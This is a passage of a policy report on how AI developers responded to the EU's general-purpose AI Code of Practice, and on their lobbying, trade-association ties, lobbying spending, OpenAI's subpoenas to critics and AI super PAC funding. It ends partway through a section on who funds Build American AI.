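The code's transparency and copyright chapters cover Article 53 of the Act, which applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Its safety and security chapter covers Article 55, which applies only to providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

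Under the transparency chapter, a developer documents each model before putting it on the market and keeps old versions of the documentation. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* says the developer must share the relevant parts with the AI Office, or with companies building on the model, generally within 14 days of a request.

The copyright chapter has five measures. The most specific are those on web crawlers, the programs that collect training data from websites. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* describes two of these. Measure 1.2 forbids crawlers from bypassing technical protections such as paywalls, and requires developers to exclude sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent copyright infringers. Measure 1.3 requires crawlers to obey robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner doesn't want them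 to visit. The other measures call for a copyright policy, steps to stop models producing infringing content, and a way for rights holders to complain.

The safety and security chapter requires a developer to write a safety framework, identify its models' systemic risks and work out scenarios in which the models could cause harm. Commitment 8 also affects how the company is run, since the developer must decide who oversees, owns and monitors each risk, and who checks that the others are doing their jobs. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that these people must get enough staff, money, information and computing power, and that the company must promote a "healthy risk culture".

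### What a signature changes

The AI Office mainly checks whether signatories follow the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in other ways. Some lawyers, such as UGGC Avocats in *AI Act*, call this a presumption of compliance, but the Commission says only that developers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance.

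For the first year, until August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. In January 2026 it began meeting with signatories in a task force on guidance and technical developments (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*). Membership presumably gives them some influence over how the AI Office interprets the code.

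A company that refuses to sign must tell the AI Office what it does instead and explain how this satisfies the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's own measures with the code's. The FAQ also warns that companies that don't sign may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about them. A company that signs only some chapters loses the code's easier way of showing compliance for the rest. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

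Refusing might also carry a risk in American courts. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argue in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a court could treat a failure to follow the code as a lack of reasonable care if a model later caused harm. Both favour strict enforcement of the Act, and Nemitz is a former Commission director. They are predicting the outcome of lawsuits that nobody has yet brought.

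The Commission gained full powers over these developers on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand technical documents, evaluate models and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) notes that the office can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with revenue of $50 billion could therefore be fined up to $1.5 billion, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

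Late that August the Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. It was still reviewing the answers in October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission has not named the companies, and a request for information does not mean it suspects a violation.

### Who signed, and the reasons they gave

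Kroet (2025) counted 26 signatories on the European Commission's first list, in August 2025. The number rose to 28 by April 2026. By September 2026, eight small companies were no longer on the list and one had joined, leaving 21 full signatories. The Commission separately listed xAI, which had signed only the safety and security chapter. None of the main developers changed its position.

| Developer | Status in July 2025 | Chapters signed | What it objected to |
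|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mission-bound | All three | Nothing specific; asked for flexibility |
| OpenAI | Mission-bound | All three | Nothing specific; wanted simpler rules for small companies |
| Google | Ordinary | All three | Copyright, slower approvals, exposure of trade secrets |
| Microsoft | Ordinary | All three | No known objection |
| Amazon | Ordinary | All three | No known objection |
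| Mistral | Ordinary | All three | No known objection to the code; had asked for a delay of the Act |
| xAI | Ordinary | Safety and security | Copyright, and unspecified parts outside safety |
| Meta | Ordinary | None | Legal uncertainty and measures beyond the Act |

Anthropic wrote that the code "advances the principles of transparency, safety and accountability". It specifically praised the duty to write a safety framework, which it said built on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. It asked the AI Office to keep the code flexible, because developers were still learning how to assess systemic risks.

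OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* also described the code as close to what the company already did, citing its safety framework and system cards. But most of the announcement was about business. OpenAI called EU countries "amongst our top markets globally" and introduced a campaign to build data centres and work with European governments. It complained that regulation had too often been the focus in Europe. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before the Commission could impose fines, repeated the company's support and described a new governance framework that explains how OpenAI's practices match the code.

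Google signed the whole code while objecting to parts of it. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google warned that departing from EU copyright law, delaying approvals or exposing trade secrets "could chill European model development and deployment". The first complaint concerns the copyright chapter, probably Measure 1.3. It did not come only from industry, since Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, had criticised the equivalent measure in the March draft and found that draft unnecessarily restrictive on copyright. The other two objections probably concern the risk assessments in the safety and security chapter and the documents that developers must give to the AI Office and to companies using their models, though Google did not name the provisions.

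Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign but still needed to read the documents. In remarks reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he said Microsoft wanted "to find a way to be supportive" and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry. He seems to have cared more about good relations with the regulator than about any particular clause.

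Neither Amazon nor Mistral is known to have explained why it signed. Mistral's decision is more surprising because it had recently joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay of the Act, as The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* noted. It was still among the first to commit to the code, before Anthropic or Google. These positions are compatible, since a company that fails to get a law postponed can still choose the easiest way to comply with it.

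xAI said that it "supports AI safety" but that the code's copyright provisions were "clearly (an) over-reach", according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" without identifying them. As it left out the transparency chapter too, it presumably meant the documentation rules. xAI must still prove by other means that it meets the Act's duties on both subjects.

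Meta refused to sign the code on 18 July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the code created "legal uncertainties" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He did not name a specific provision. The Commission maintains that the code adds nothing to developers' obligations under the Act.

Kaplan had a point about scope. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with copyright law, while the code specifies which websites a crawler should avoid. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks, while Commitment 8 of the code covers a company's internal culture. But the Commission can fairly reply that this extra detail describes one way to comply and a developer may propose another.

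He also had a point about uncertainty. The Commission wrote its October 2026 report on Commitment 8 because companies needed help interpreting it, and the report found that the measure on allocating responsibility needed the most clarification. But refusing to sign does not solve this problem, because Meta has to persuade the AI Office that its own measures are good enough, with less guidance than a signatory gets.

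Neither argument fully explains Meta's decision. Nemitz and Oueslati report that the company announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, five months before the text was final.

### What could explain the pattern

Both mission-bound developers signed the full code, but so did four of the six ordinary corporations in the table. Most of the smaller signatories, including IBM, are also ordinary companies. A mission may make a company somewhat more willing to sign, though two cases are too few to tell, and it clearly isn't necessary. Meta, xAI and Google each made a different choice, although all three were ordinary corporations by July 2025 and were controlled by their founders, so neither corporate form nor founder control explains the difference.

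Publishing open-weight models does not seem enough to explain Meta's refusal, since Mistral has published many and signed all three chapters. Open weights do make some promises about managing risk harder to keep, because the developer cannot recall its models. DeepSeek and Alibaba, Chinese developers that also publish weights, have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But refusing gives an open-weight developer little relief from the Act's requirements. Arab48 explains that the Act exempts some open-source models from part of the documentation, but not those with systemic risk, and that the duties on copyright and training data remain.

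Copyright explains xAI's choice better than Meta's. xAI named copyright as its main objection and did not sign that chapter. If Meta had objected only to copyright, it could still have signed the safety and security chapter, as xAI did. Google shared the objection but signed anyway, so concern about copyright was not enough to stop a company from signing. All these companies train on large amounts of text from the web, so it is hard to argue that one of them was uniquely exposed on copyright.

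European regulators had fined both Meta and Google heavily before the code existed, so past fines do not explain why Google signed and Meta refused. Later disputes had no visible effect on signatures. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), but Google was still listed as a signatory in September. xAI also remained a signatory after the Commission opened a formal investigation of X in January over sexualised images made with Grok.

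The companies' decisions mostly fit their dependence on European customers. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to AI models to European businesses, which need documentation from their suppliers and may prefer a supplier that the regulator trusts. Mistral's home market is in the EU. Meta has a huge European audience, but in 2025 it gave its Llama models away and earned its money from advertising, so it had fewer buyers to reassure. This explanation is partly guesswork, because OpenAI is the only one of these companies known to have mentioned its European sales when it signed. It also doesn't explain xAI's choice between chapters.

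American politics may also have influenced Meta. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that US companies used the threat of not signing to weaken the code and to show support for a government that opposed European digital rules. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's early refusal fits Nemitz and Oueslati's account, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed even though they also had reason to please the US government.

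### How much a signature shows

Signing the Code is better evidence of a company's intentions than a press statement because a regulator can hold the company to its commitments. A signatory has to name the people responsible for each risk in its safety framework, and the AI Office can ask whether those people have enough staff and money. Remaining a signatory after 2 August 2026 is slightly better evidence than signing in 2025, when the AI Office had promised to be patient and could not yet fine anyone.

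Supporting a bill can reveal more about a developer's views than signing the code. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 helped create duties that no developer would otherwise have had in California. Signing the code created none of the underlying duties, because Articles 53 and 55 of the Act bind Meta, which refused to sign, as much as Anthropic. A company that disliked the whole Act could still sign to save itself trouble, and Mistral's request for a delay suggests that at least one signatory had mixed feelings about the Act.

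A company can also use its signature to argue against other regulation. OpenAI's signature carried legal consequences in Europe, but the company also used it to ask Governor Newsom to accept the code in place of California's requirements.

Meta's refusal is weak evidence that it opposes safety measures, since it still has to take them. Meta and xAI both signed the White House's voluntary commitments in September 2026 (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), but those created no legal duties. xAI's partial signature is better evidence of its preferences than Meta's refusal is of Meta's. xAI accepted the chapter written for the most dangerous models and rejected the ones on copyright and documentation, which is consistent with Musk's support for SB 1047 a year earlier.

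## Private lobbying, trade associations and lobbying expenditure

Companies write public letters to persuade, so it helps to compare them with records kept for other purposes, such as an official's meeting notes or a quarterly report of lobbying costs. Some of the most detailed records about AI developers come from Brussels, where the European Commission must release many of its documents on request.

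### What developers asked for in Brussels

The EU's AI Act puts strict duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The Mozilla Foundation noted that the Commission's original draft effectively exempted developers of general-purpose models from several of these duties, because a system designed for no specific use would automatically fall outside the high-risk category. Later drafts suggested treating such systems as high-risk in themselves.

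OpenAI lobbied against that change. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used freedom of information requests to obtain the Commission's record of a June 2022 meeting, where three OpenAI employees told officials they were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. That September, the company sent officials a seven-page white paper with more specific requests.

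| What OpenAI asked for in September 2022 | What the law adopted in 2024 contains |
|---|---|
| General-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not be high-risk by default | Granted; their developers have separate duties |
| A system should not be high-risk just because its output could pass for a person's work | Granted; companies must mark AI-generated output instead |
| Minor uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions, should be exempt | Largely granted, unless the system profiles people |
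| Developers should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment | Granted only for changes planned in the original assessment |

Perrigo found that the version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 met the first three requests, at least in part. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told him that OpenAI "got what they asked for". Much larger companies wanted some of the same things, so OpenAI's lobbying may not have caused the changes.

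OpenAI's public statements at the time sounded quite different. In May 2023 chief executive Sam Altman asked the US Congress for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. The two positions are compatible in principle, because GPT-3 was much weaker than the systems Altman wanted to license, and the white paper was eight months old when he testified. OpenAI's spokesperson also said the draft Act had changed a great deal since the white paper. The company's dislike of the Act was also public by then. Altman told reporters in London that month that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, though he soon withdrew the warning.

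But the white paper also described OpenAI's own safeguards at length, and Perrigo read it as suggesting that these safeguards should be enough to keep the company's systems out of the high-risk category. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that companies boast about their safety work and then refuse to accept it as a legal minimum. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when it asked Washington and California to accept voluntary arrangements in place of state rules.

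Google and Microsoft argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply a model to a high-risk use, rather than on its developer. Meta also opposed strict duties for general-purpose models and sought exemptions for open-source systems, according to the Future of Life Institute. On this issue, a company controlled by a nonprofit lobbied for much the same thing as these three ordinary corporations. The final law mostly gave Google and Microsoft what they wanted on high-risk uses. Meta got a partial exemption that does not cover the most advanced models.

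Mistral and Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, lobbied their own governments during the negotiations over the EU AI Act and persuaded France and Germany to resist binding rules on the models themselves. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, advised Mistral. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, the two governments and Italy proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead. The campaign failed in its main aim, because Articles 53 and 55 of the Act are binding, but it may have helped to limit the duties. Only models with systemic risk need the full risk assessments, and few models had reached the computing threshold for that category when the negotiators agreed on it.

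Developers lobbied again over the Code of Practice, which spells out those duties. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, argued in 2025 that the drafting process favoured developers. They could attend special workshops with the experts writing the code, while civil society groups had fewer chances to speak. The experts had good reason to consult the companies that would have to follow the code, but unequal access is still a problem when the questions include how much those companies should disclose. Evidence of unequal access does not show which company asked for which change.

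### Trade associations

Trade associations have opposed most of the state safety bills, sometimes against the stated views of their own members.

| Association | Main developers involved | Positions on state safety bills | Position on preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon in 2025 | SB 53: oppose unless amended | Suggested a moratorium on state frontier laws until national standards existed |
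| Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | Amazon, Google and Meta | SB 53: oppose unless amended. RAISE Act: opposed | Supports it |
| Chamber of Progress | Anthropic's and OpenAI's membership unconfirmed | SB 53: opposed | Unconfirmed |
| Tech:NYC | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | RAISE Act: opposed the original, welcomed the rewritten version | Unconfirmed |
| AI Alliance | Meta, which launched it with IBM | SB 1047: favoured a veto. RAISE Act: opposed | Unconfirmed |

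TechNet has taken positions on AI regulation that conflict with Anthropic's. The Future of Life Institute reports that TechNet opposed SB 53, arguing that its scope was too broad and that its disclosure rules could expose trade secrets or worsen security weaknesses. Anthropic endorsed the bill. TechNet also suggested a moratorium on state frontier laws in March 2025, less than three months before Dario Amodei attacked one in The New York Times. In May 2026 it objected to Illinois's audit bill, SB 315, which both Anthropic and OpenAI supported. If the two companies were still members then, their dues helped pay for lobbying against a bill they had publicly backed.

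A company may have good reasons to stay in an association that it disagrees with on one bill. TechNet works on other matters that affect its members, and Anthropic may have argued against its position on SB 53 and lost. Legislators probably paid more attention to a named developer's endorsement than to another trade group's objection. Still, Anthropic quit one association, ITI, in September 2026 over a policy dispute about chip exports, and it is not known to have done anything similar over SB 53.

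TechNet's opposition to SB 53 was less of a contradiction for OpenAI, because the company was seeking an exemption from most of the bill.

Because Meta belonged to three of the groups that opposed the RAISE Act, the Future of Life Institute records that Meta opposed the bill through them. That is a reasonable guess, though a member may not share its group's position. The link is closest with the AI Alliance, which objected in its statement on SB 1047 mainly to the bill's burdens on open-source AI, as Meta had done in its own letter. But more than 50 organisations, including universities and NASA, joined Meta and IBM at the Alliance's launch, and it's unlikely that all of them had a view on the bill.

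CCIA has kept fighting state laws one at a time. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast. CCIA was not on the list of organisations that praised the FRONTIER Act in July, even though the bill as introduced would have preempted some state laws.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to talk to governments about AI policy. The forum did not plan to lobby, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023).

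### Federal lobbying expenditure

Both mission-bound developers have rapidly increased their federal lobbying spending, but Meta still spends far more than either. Most of the annual figures below come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories During First Year*, an analysis by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and dashes mark missing figures.

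| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | Jan.–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–Sept. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | about 24.3 | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Amazon | — | 17.9 | 4.4 | — | — |
| Alphabet (Google) | about 14.9 | 16.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 | — |
| Microsoft | about 10.3 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 3.0 | — |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic | 0.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| X (merged with xAI in March 2025) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | — |

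The 2024 figures for Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft are approximate because Issue One gave only the percentage changes from that year. Anthropic's 2024 total is the least certain because it comes from PowerMap (2026), which mislabels several other companies' 2025 totals as 2024 totals. Amazon's 2025 total is from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and Anthropic's is from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

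The table's figures for the first two quarters of 2026 come mainly from Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). For the third quarter, Meta's figures come from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and those for the other two companies come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

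Analysts do not always count the same filings. For the first quarter of 2026, Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported $2.9 million in lobbying spending for Google, while Issue One reported $4.1 million for Alphabet, probably because Alphabet's subsidiaries file separately. Companies can also choose between two accounting methods, one from the lobbying law and one from the tax code. Infobae notes that this prevents an exact comparison of Nvidia's spending with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. A gap of a few hundred thousand dollars between companies may therefore mean little.

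Anthropic spent about $5.6 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, OpenAI about $3.8 million and Meta $19 million. Anthropic was asking Congress for binding tests and a power to block dangerous models, so Brendan Steinhauser of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action was not quite right when he told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation and no accountability.

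Lobbying totals show how much a company spends, but not which side of an issue it takes or how much that issue matters to it. During the Senate's debate on the moratorium in the second quarter of 2025, Meta's spending fell to $5.8 million from $8 million the quarter before, according to Axios (2025). Anthropic's rose from $360,000 to $920,000, as Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and later coverage show. Press reports described the moratorium as a top priority for Meta, which supported it, while Anthropic publicly opposed it.

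The subjects listed in the filings are not much more informative. In early 2026 Anthropic lobbied on military procurement and "acceptable use policy", both central to its dispute with the Pentagon over how the armed forces could use Claude. Axios reported that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company in June, and its models went offline while it negotiated. Much of Anthropic's record spending that year could have gone on protecting its business. In the third quarter the company also lobbied on children's online safety, the electricity costs of data centres and an executive order that renamed AI "superintelligence", according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

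In the same quarter, OpenAI lobbied on subjects closer to frontier safety, including cybersecurity assessments of its most advanced models, oversight of AI safety, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. But the filing does not show whether OpenAI wanted more oversight or less. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) also notes that spending on lobbying does not mean a company got what it wanted.

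Interviews can help to fill this gap. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that AI companies were trying to stop tougher regulation and shape rules on testing and data centres. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought the companies were lobbying as much to deter regulation as to win government support for their industry. Her description may well fit the companies as a group, but she was not comparing individual developers.

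Some lobbying firms also represent several developers at once. Issue One found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for a total of 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026. Of these, 31 worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies. Some firms therefore worked for companies that disagreed about safety bills.

The evidence of what Anthropic wanted is better on the moratorium. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) cited two people familiar with the matter who said that Anthropic had been lobbying members of Congress to vote against the bill containing it. The report appeared on 30 May, six days before Amodei's article in The New York Times, so Anthropic had taken a political risk before it said anything there. According to another source, White House staff were already annoyed and complained that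 the company had hired several former Biden officials. Anthropic declined to comment. The sources were anonymous, but their account matches what the company soon said in public.

Anthropic was also trying to sell to the government it was lobbying. By September 2025 it was offering federal agencies a year of Claude for $1. FedScoop's *Anthropic makes its pitch to DC* describes a week that month when the company's executives promoted government use of Claude in Washington while Amodei called for basic transparency rules.

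### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In August 2025, with SB 53 before the California legislature and OpenAI's restructuring under review, OpenAI sent subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised it. A subpoena is a legally enforceable demand for documents or testimony. On the evening of 19 August, a man came to Tyler Johnston's home in Oklahoma to serve one. Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies and had published a 50-page report about OpenAI (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*).

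OpenAI subpoenaed both Johnston and his organisation, the Midas Project. Johnston said publicly that OpenAI was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about the restructuring. He wrote that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Elon Musk funded him, he would have said no (Fortune (2025)).

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, was having dinner with his wife when a sheriff's deputy served him with OpenAI's subpoena. OpenAI asked for documents about any part Musk had played in founding Encode, and communications with Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to a news report quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #15*. Calvin said no such documents existed. In October, after Newsom had signed the bill, he added that OpenAI had also asked for his private communications with California legislators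 and former OpenAI employees.

OpenAI cited its lawsuit with Musk, who was trying to stop the restructuring, as its reason. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case and that the company wanted to find out about possible conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. He said that using a sheriff's office to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only submitted comments on harmonising the bill with other standards (The Decoder).

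Part of this explanation is reasonable, since Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and a company sued by a rival has a legitimate interest in whether the rival is paying its critics. But that interest does not explain why OpenAI needed to know which journalists or legislators a one-person nonprofit had talked to. Answering such a demand takes a small organisation time and money, and people may be less willing to talk to it afterwards.

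The subpoenas are weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted SB 53 to contain, but better evidence of how it treated people trying to influence the bill and the restructuring. OpenAI's nonprofit board, which controlled the business at the time, did not prevent the subpoenas.

### What the records miss

Federal lobbying reports leave out most of the lobbying that shaped SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, because the companies did it in state capitals. Congress is exempt from the federal freedom of information law, so a developer's memo to a senator usually stays private unless someone leaks it, and there is even less record of conversations.

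Leaked and released documents also cover some companies more fully than others. No published document shows Anthropic privately fighting the AI Act, but Anthropic was a small company when OpenAI sent its white paper to Brussels, and it released its first Claude model only in March 2023. Axios reported that Anthropic registered to lobby in Washington for the first time that year and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter, when Meta spent $5.1 million. Anthropic had less reason than Google or Microsoft to lobby in Europe, and reporters had less reason to request its correspondence.

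Leaks also depend on unhappy insiders, such as the OpenAI employee who told a reporter about the staff's tense meeting with Lehane in 2026. Employees who trust their company's leaders are less likely to leak, even if the company is privately asking for weaker rules.

The most important gap in what is known about Anthropic's lobbying concerns SB 53. The company worked on the bill with Senator Wiener, but no public record shows whether it asked legislators to drop the bill's audit requirement, argued for keeping it or did neither.

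## Who funds the AI super PACs

It is harder to tell whether an AI developer is behind election spending than behind lobbying. Federal lobbying reports list the company that paid, but election filings often list an executive, an investor or a nonprofit that keeps its donors secret. Two large networks of committees campaigned over AI policy before the November 2026 elections. OpenAI's president helped fund Leading the Future, which supports light regulation, while Anthropic and some of its staff funded Public First, which supports stronger safeguards. Meta set up its own committees with company money.

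### Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with a plan to spend $100 million supporting candidates friendly to the AI industry and opposing those it thought were holding the industry back (Fortune, 2025). The approach came from cryptocurrency companies, whose super PAC Fairshake spent about $200 million on candidates of both parties in 2024. Congress later passed a major bill on stablecoins, a type of digital currency, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026).

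The main super PAC passes money to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. It also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group that runs ads about policy.

The main committee had reported receipts of nearly $76 million by 30 June 2026, according to Inc. (2026). Almost all of it came from four people. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Smaller donors included the investors Ron Conway, who gave Think Big $500,000, and Joe Lonsdale, whose company gave American Mission $250,000 (NOTUS (2026)).

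Reports differ on whether Andreessen Horowitz itself gave anything. NOTUS describes the founders' 2025 gifts as personal, while Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) attributes the $50 million to the two men and their firm. The firm has also invested in OpenAI. OpenAI's charter binds its directors to a mission but does not stop investors from spending their own money to defeat the author of a safety bill.

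Leading the Future says it wants a national framework for AI and opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". In 2025, it and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state laws, Transformer reported. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, denied to CNBC that the group was against state laws and pointed to its support for New York's RAISE Act, but the group supported only the version that Governor Hochul had weakened.

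### Public First

Public First Action, founded by former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, is a nonprofit that gives money to super PACs. Leading the Future's super PAC, by contrast, collects money from named donors and gives some of it to a nonprofit. Public First Action has ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Jobs and Democracy backs Democrats, Defending Our Values backs Republicans, and Public First backs both.

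The group wants developers to disclose more about their models and opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Washington produced a "comprehensive federal approach". So both networks could accept a federal law that overrides state laws, and they disagree mainly about how strong it must be. The plans OpenAI and Anthropic published in June differed in much the same way.

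Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Public First super PAC $1 million of his own money in May 2026, which the committee could spend on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave the same committee more than $2 million. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000 to the network's PACs and told Transformer that the existence of Leading the Future had particularly motivated him.

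### What Anthropic's money may pay for

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million of company money on 12 February 2026 and announced another $20 million on 21 July. When it announced the first gift, Anthropic (2026) mentioned no restriction on election spending. It wrote that "vast resources" had flowed to political organisations on the other side and that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines".

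Journalists took Anthropic's $20 million gift as a contribution to the election fight, as in Bloomberg Law's headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Two months later, a spokesperson said that Anthropic had restricted the gift "from being used to influence federal elections". According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, the company disclosed the restriction only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions.

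The July statement was broader. Anthropic (2026) wrote that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for "federal, state, or local office". The February restriction may have covered state and local races too, and the spokesperson gave a shortened version, or the company may have extended it later. The agreement between Anthropic and Public First Action is not public.

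The restriction may not reveal much about Anthropic's principles, because the company, as a federal contractor, had a legal reason to impose it. Anthropic's silence about the restriction also helped Public First, because for two months donors and politicians could believe that one of the richest AI companies was ready to pay for campaign advertisements.

A gift that can't be spent on elections can still help a group spend more on them, because money is interchangeable. Lawyers have usually taken the limit on a 501(c)(4) group's election work to be just under half of its spending. Suppose a group has $20 million in unrestricted gifts. It can spend just under $10 million on elections and has to use the rest for things like polling and public education. If a company then gives it $20 million for education only, the group has $40 million and can spend nearly all of its original $20 million on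 elections. The gift doubles what the group can spend on elections, even though none of the company's money pays for election advertisements.

Public First Action probably did not need this extra room, at least in the first half of 2026. By 30 June it said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, and CNBC put the network's election spending at about $20 million. The other $60 million alone would have allowed nearly $30 million of election spending. Anthropic's gift more likely covered costs that other donors would have had to meet, which left more of their money for campaigns.

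The line between education and electioneering is also unclear. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards. Transformer noted that such an advertisement does not necessarily count as political activity under tax rules, because it does not tell anyone how to vote. Nobody outside the group knows whether Anthropic's money paid for it. Still, the restriction rules out the most direct use of the money, giving it to a super PAC to support or attack a candidate.

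### OpenAI and Greg Brockman's gifts

OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, that it had not donated to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no employee-funded PAC. It described the Brockmans' gifts as personal and said that it did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations". Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed the post for employees the same day.

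The reported federal filings are consistent with this, since they list the Brockmans as donors and not OpenAI. But a month before the post, Nathan Leamer, executive director of Build American AI, told Transformer that "four separate entities", including OpenAI, funded his work. He later added that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI also denied that it or the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

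Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president, Greg Brockman. The Brockmans supplied about half of the $50.3 million that Leading the Future reported for 2025, and the super PAC gave $5 million to Build American AI that year. Their money could have reached Leamer's group even if neither they nor OpenAI donated to it directly. Build American AI does not have to name its donors, so public filings cannot confirm whether OpenAI was one of them.

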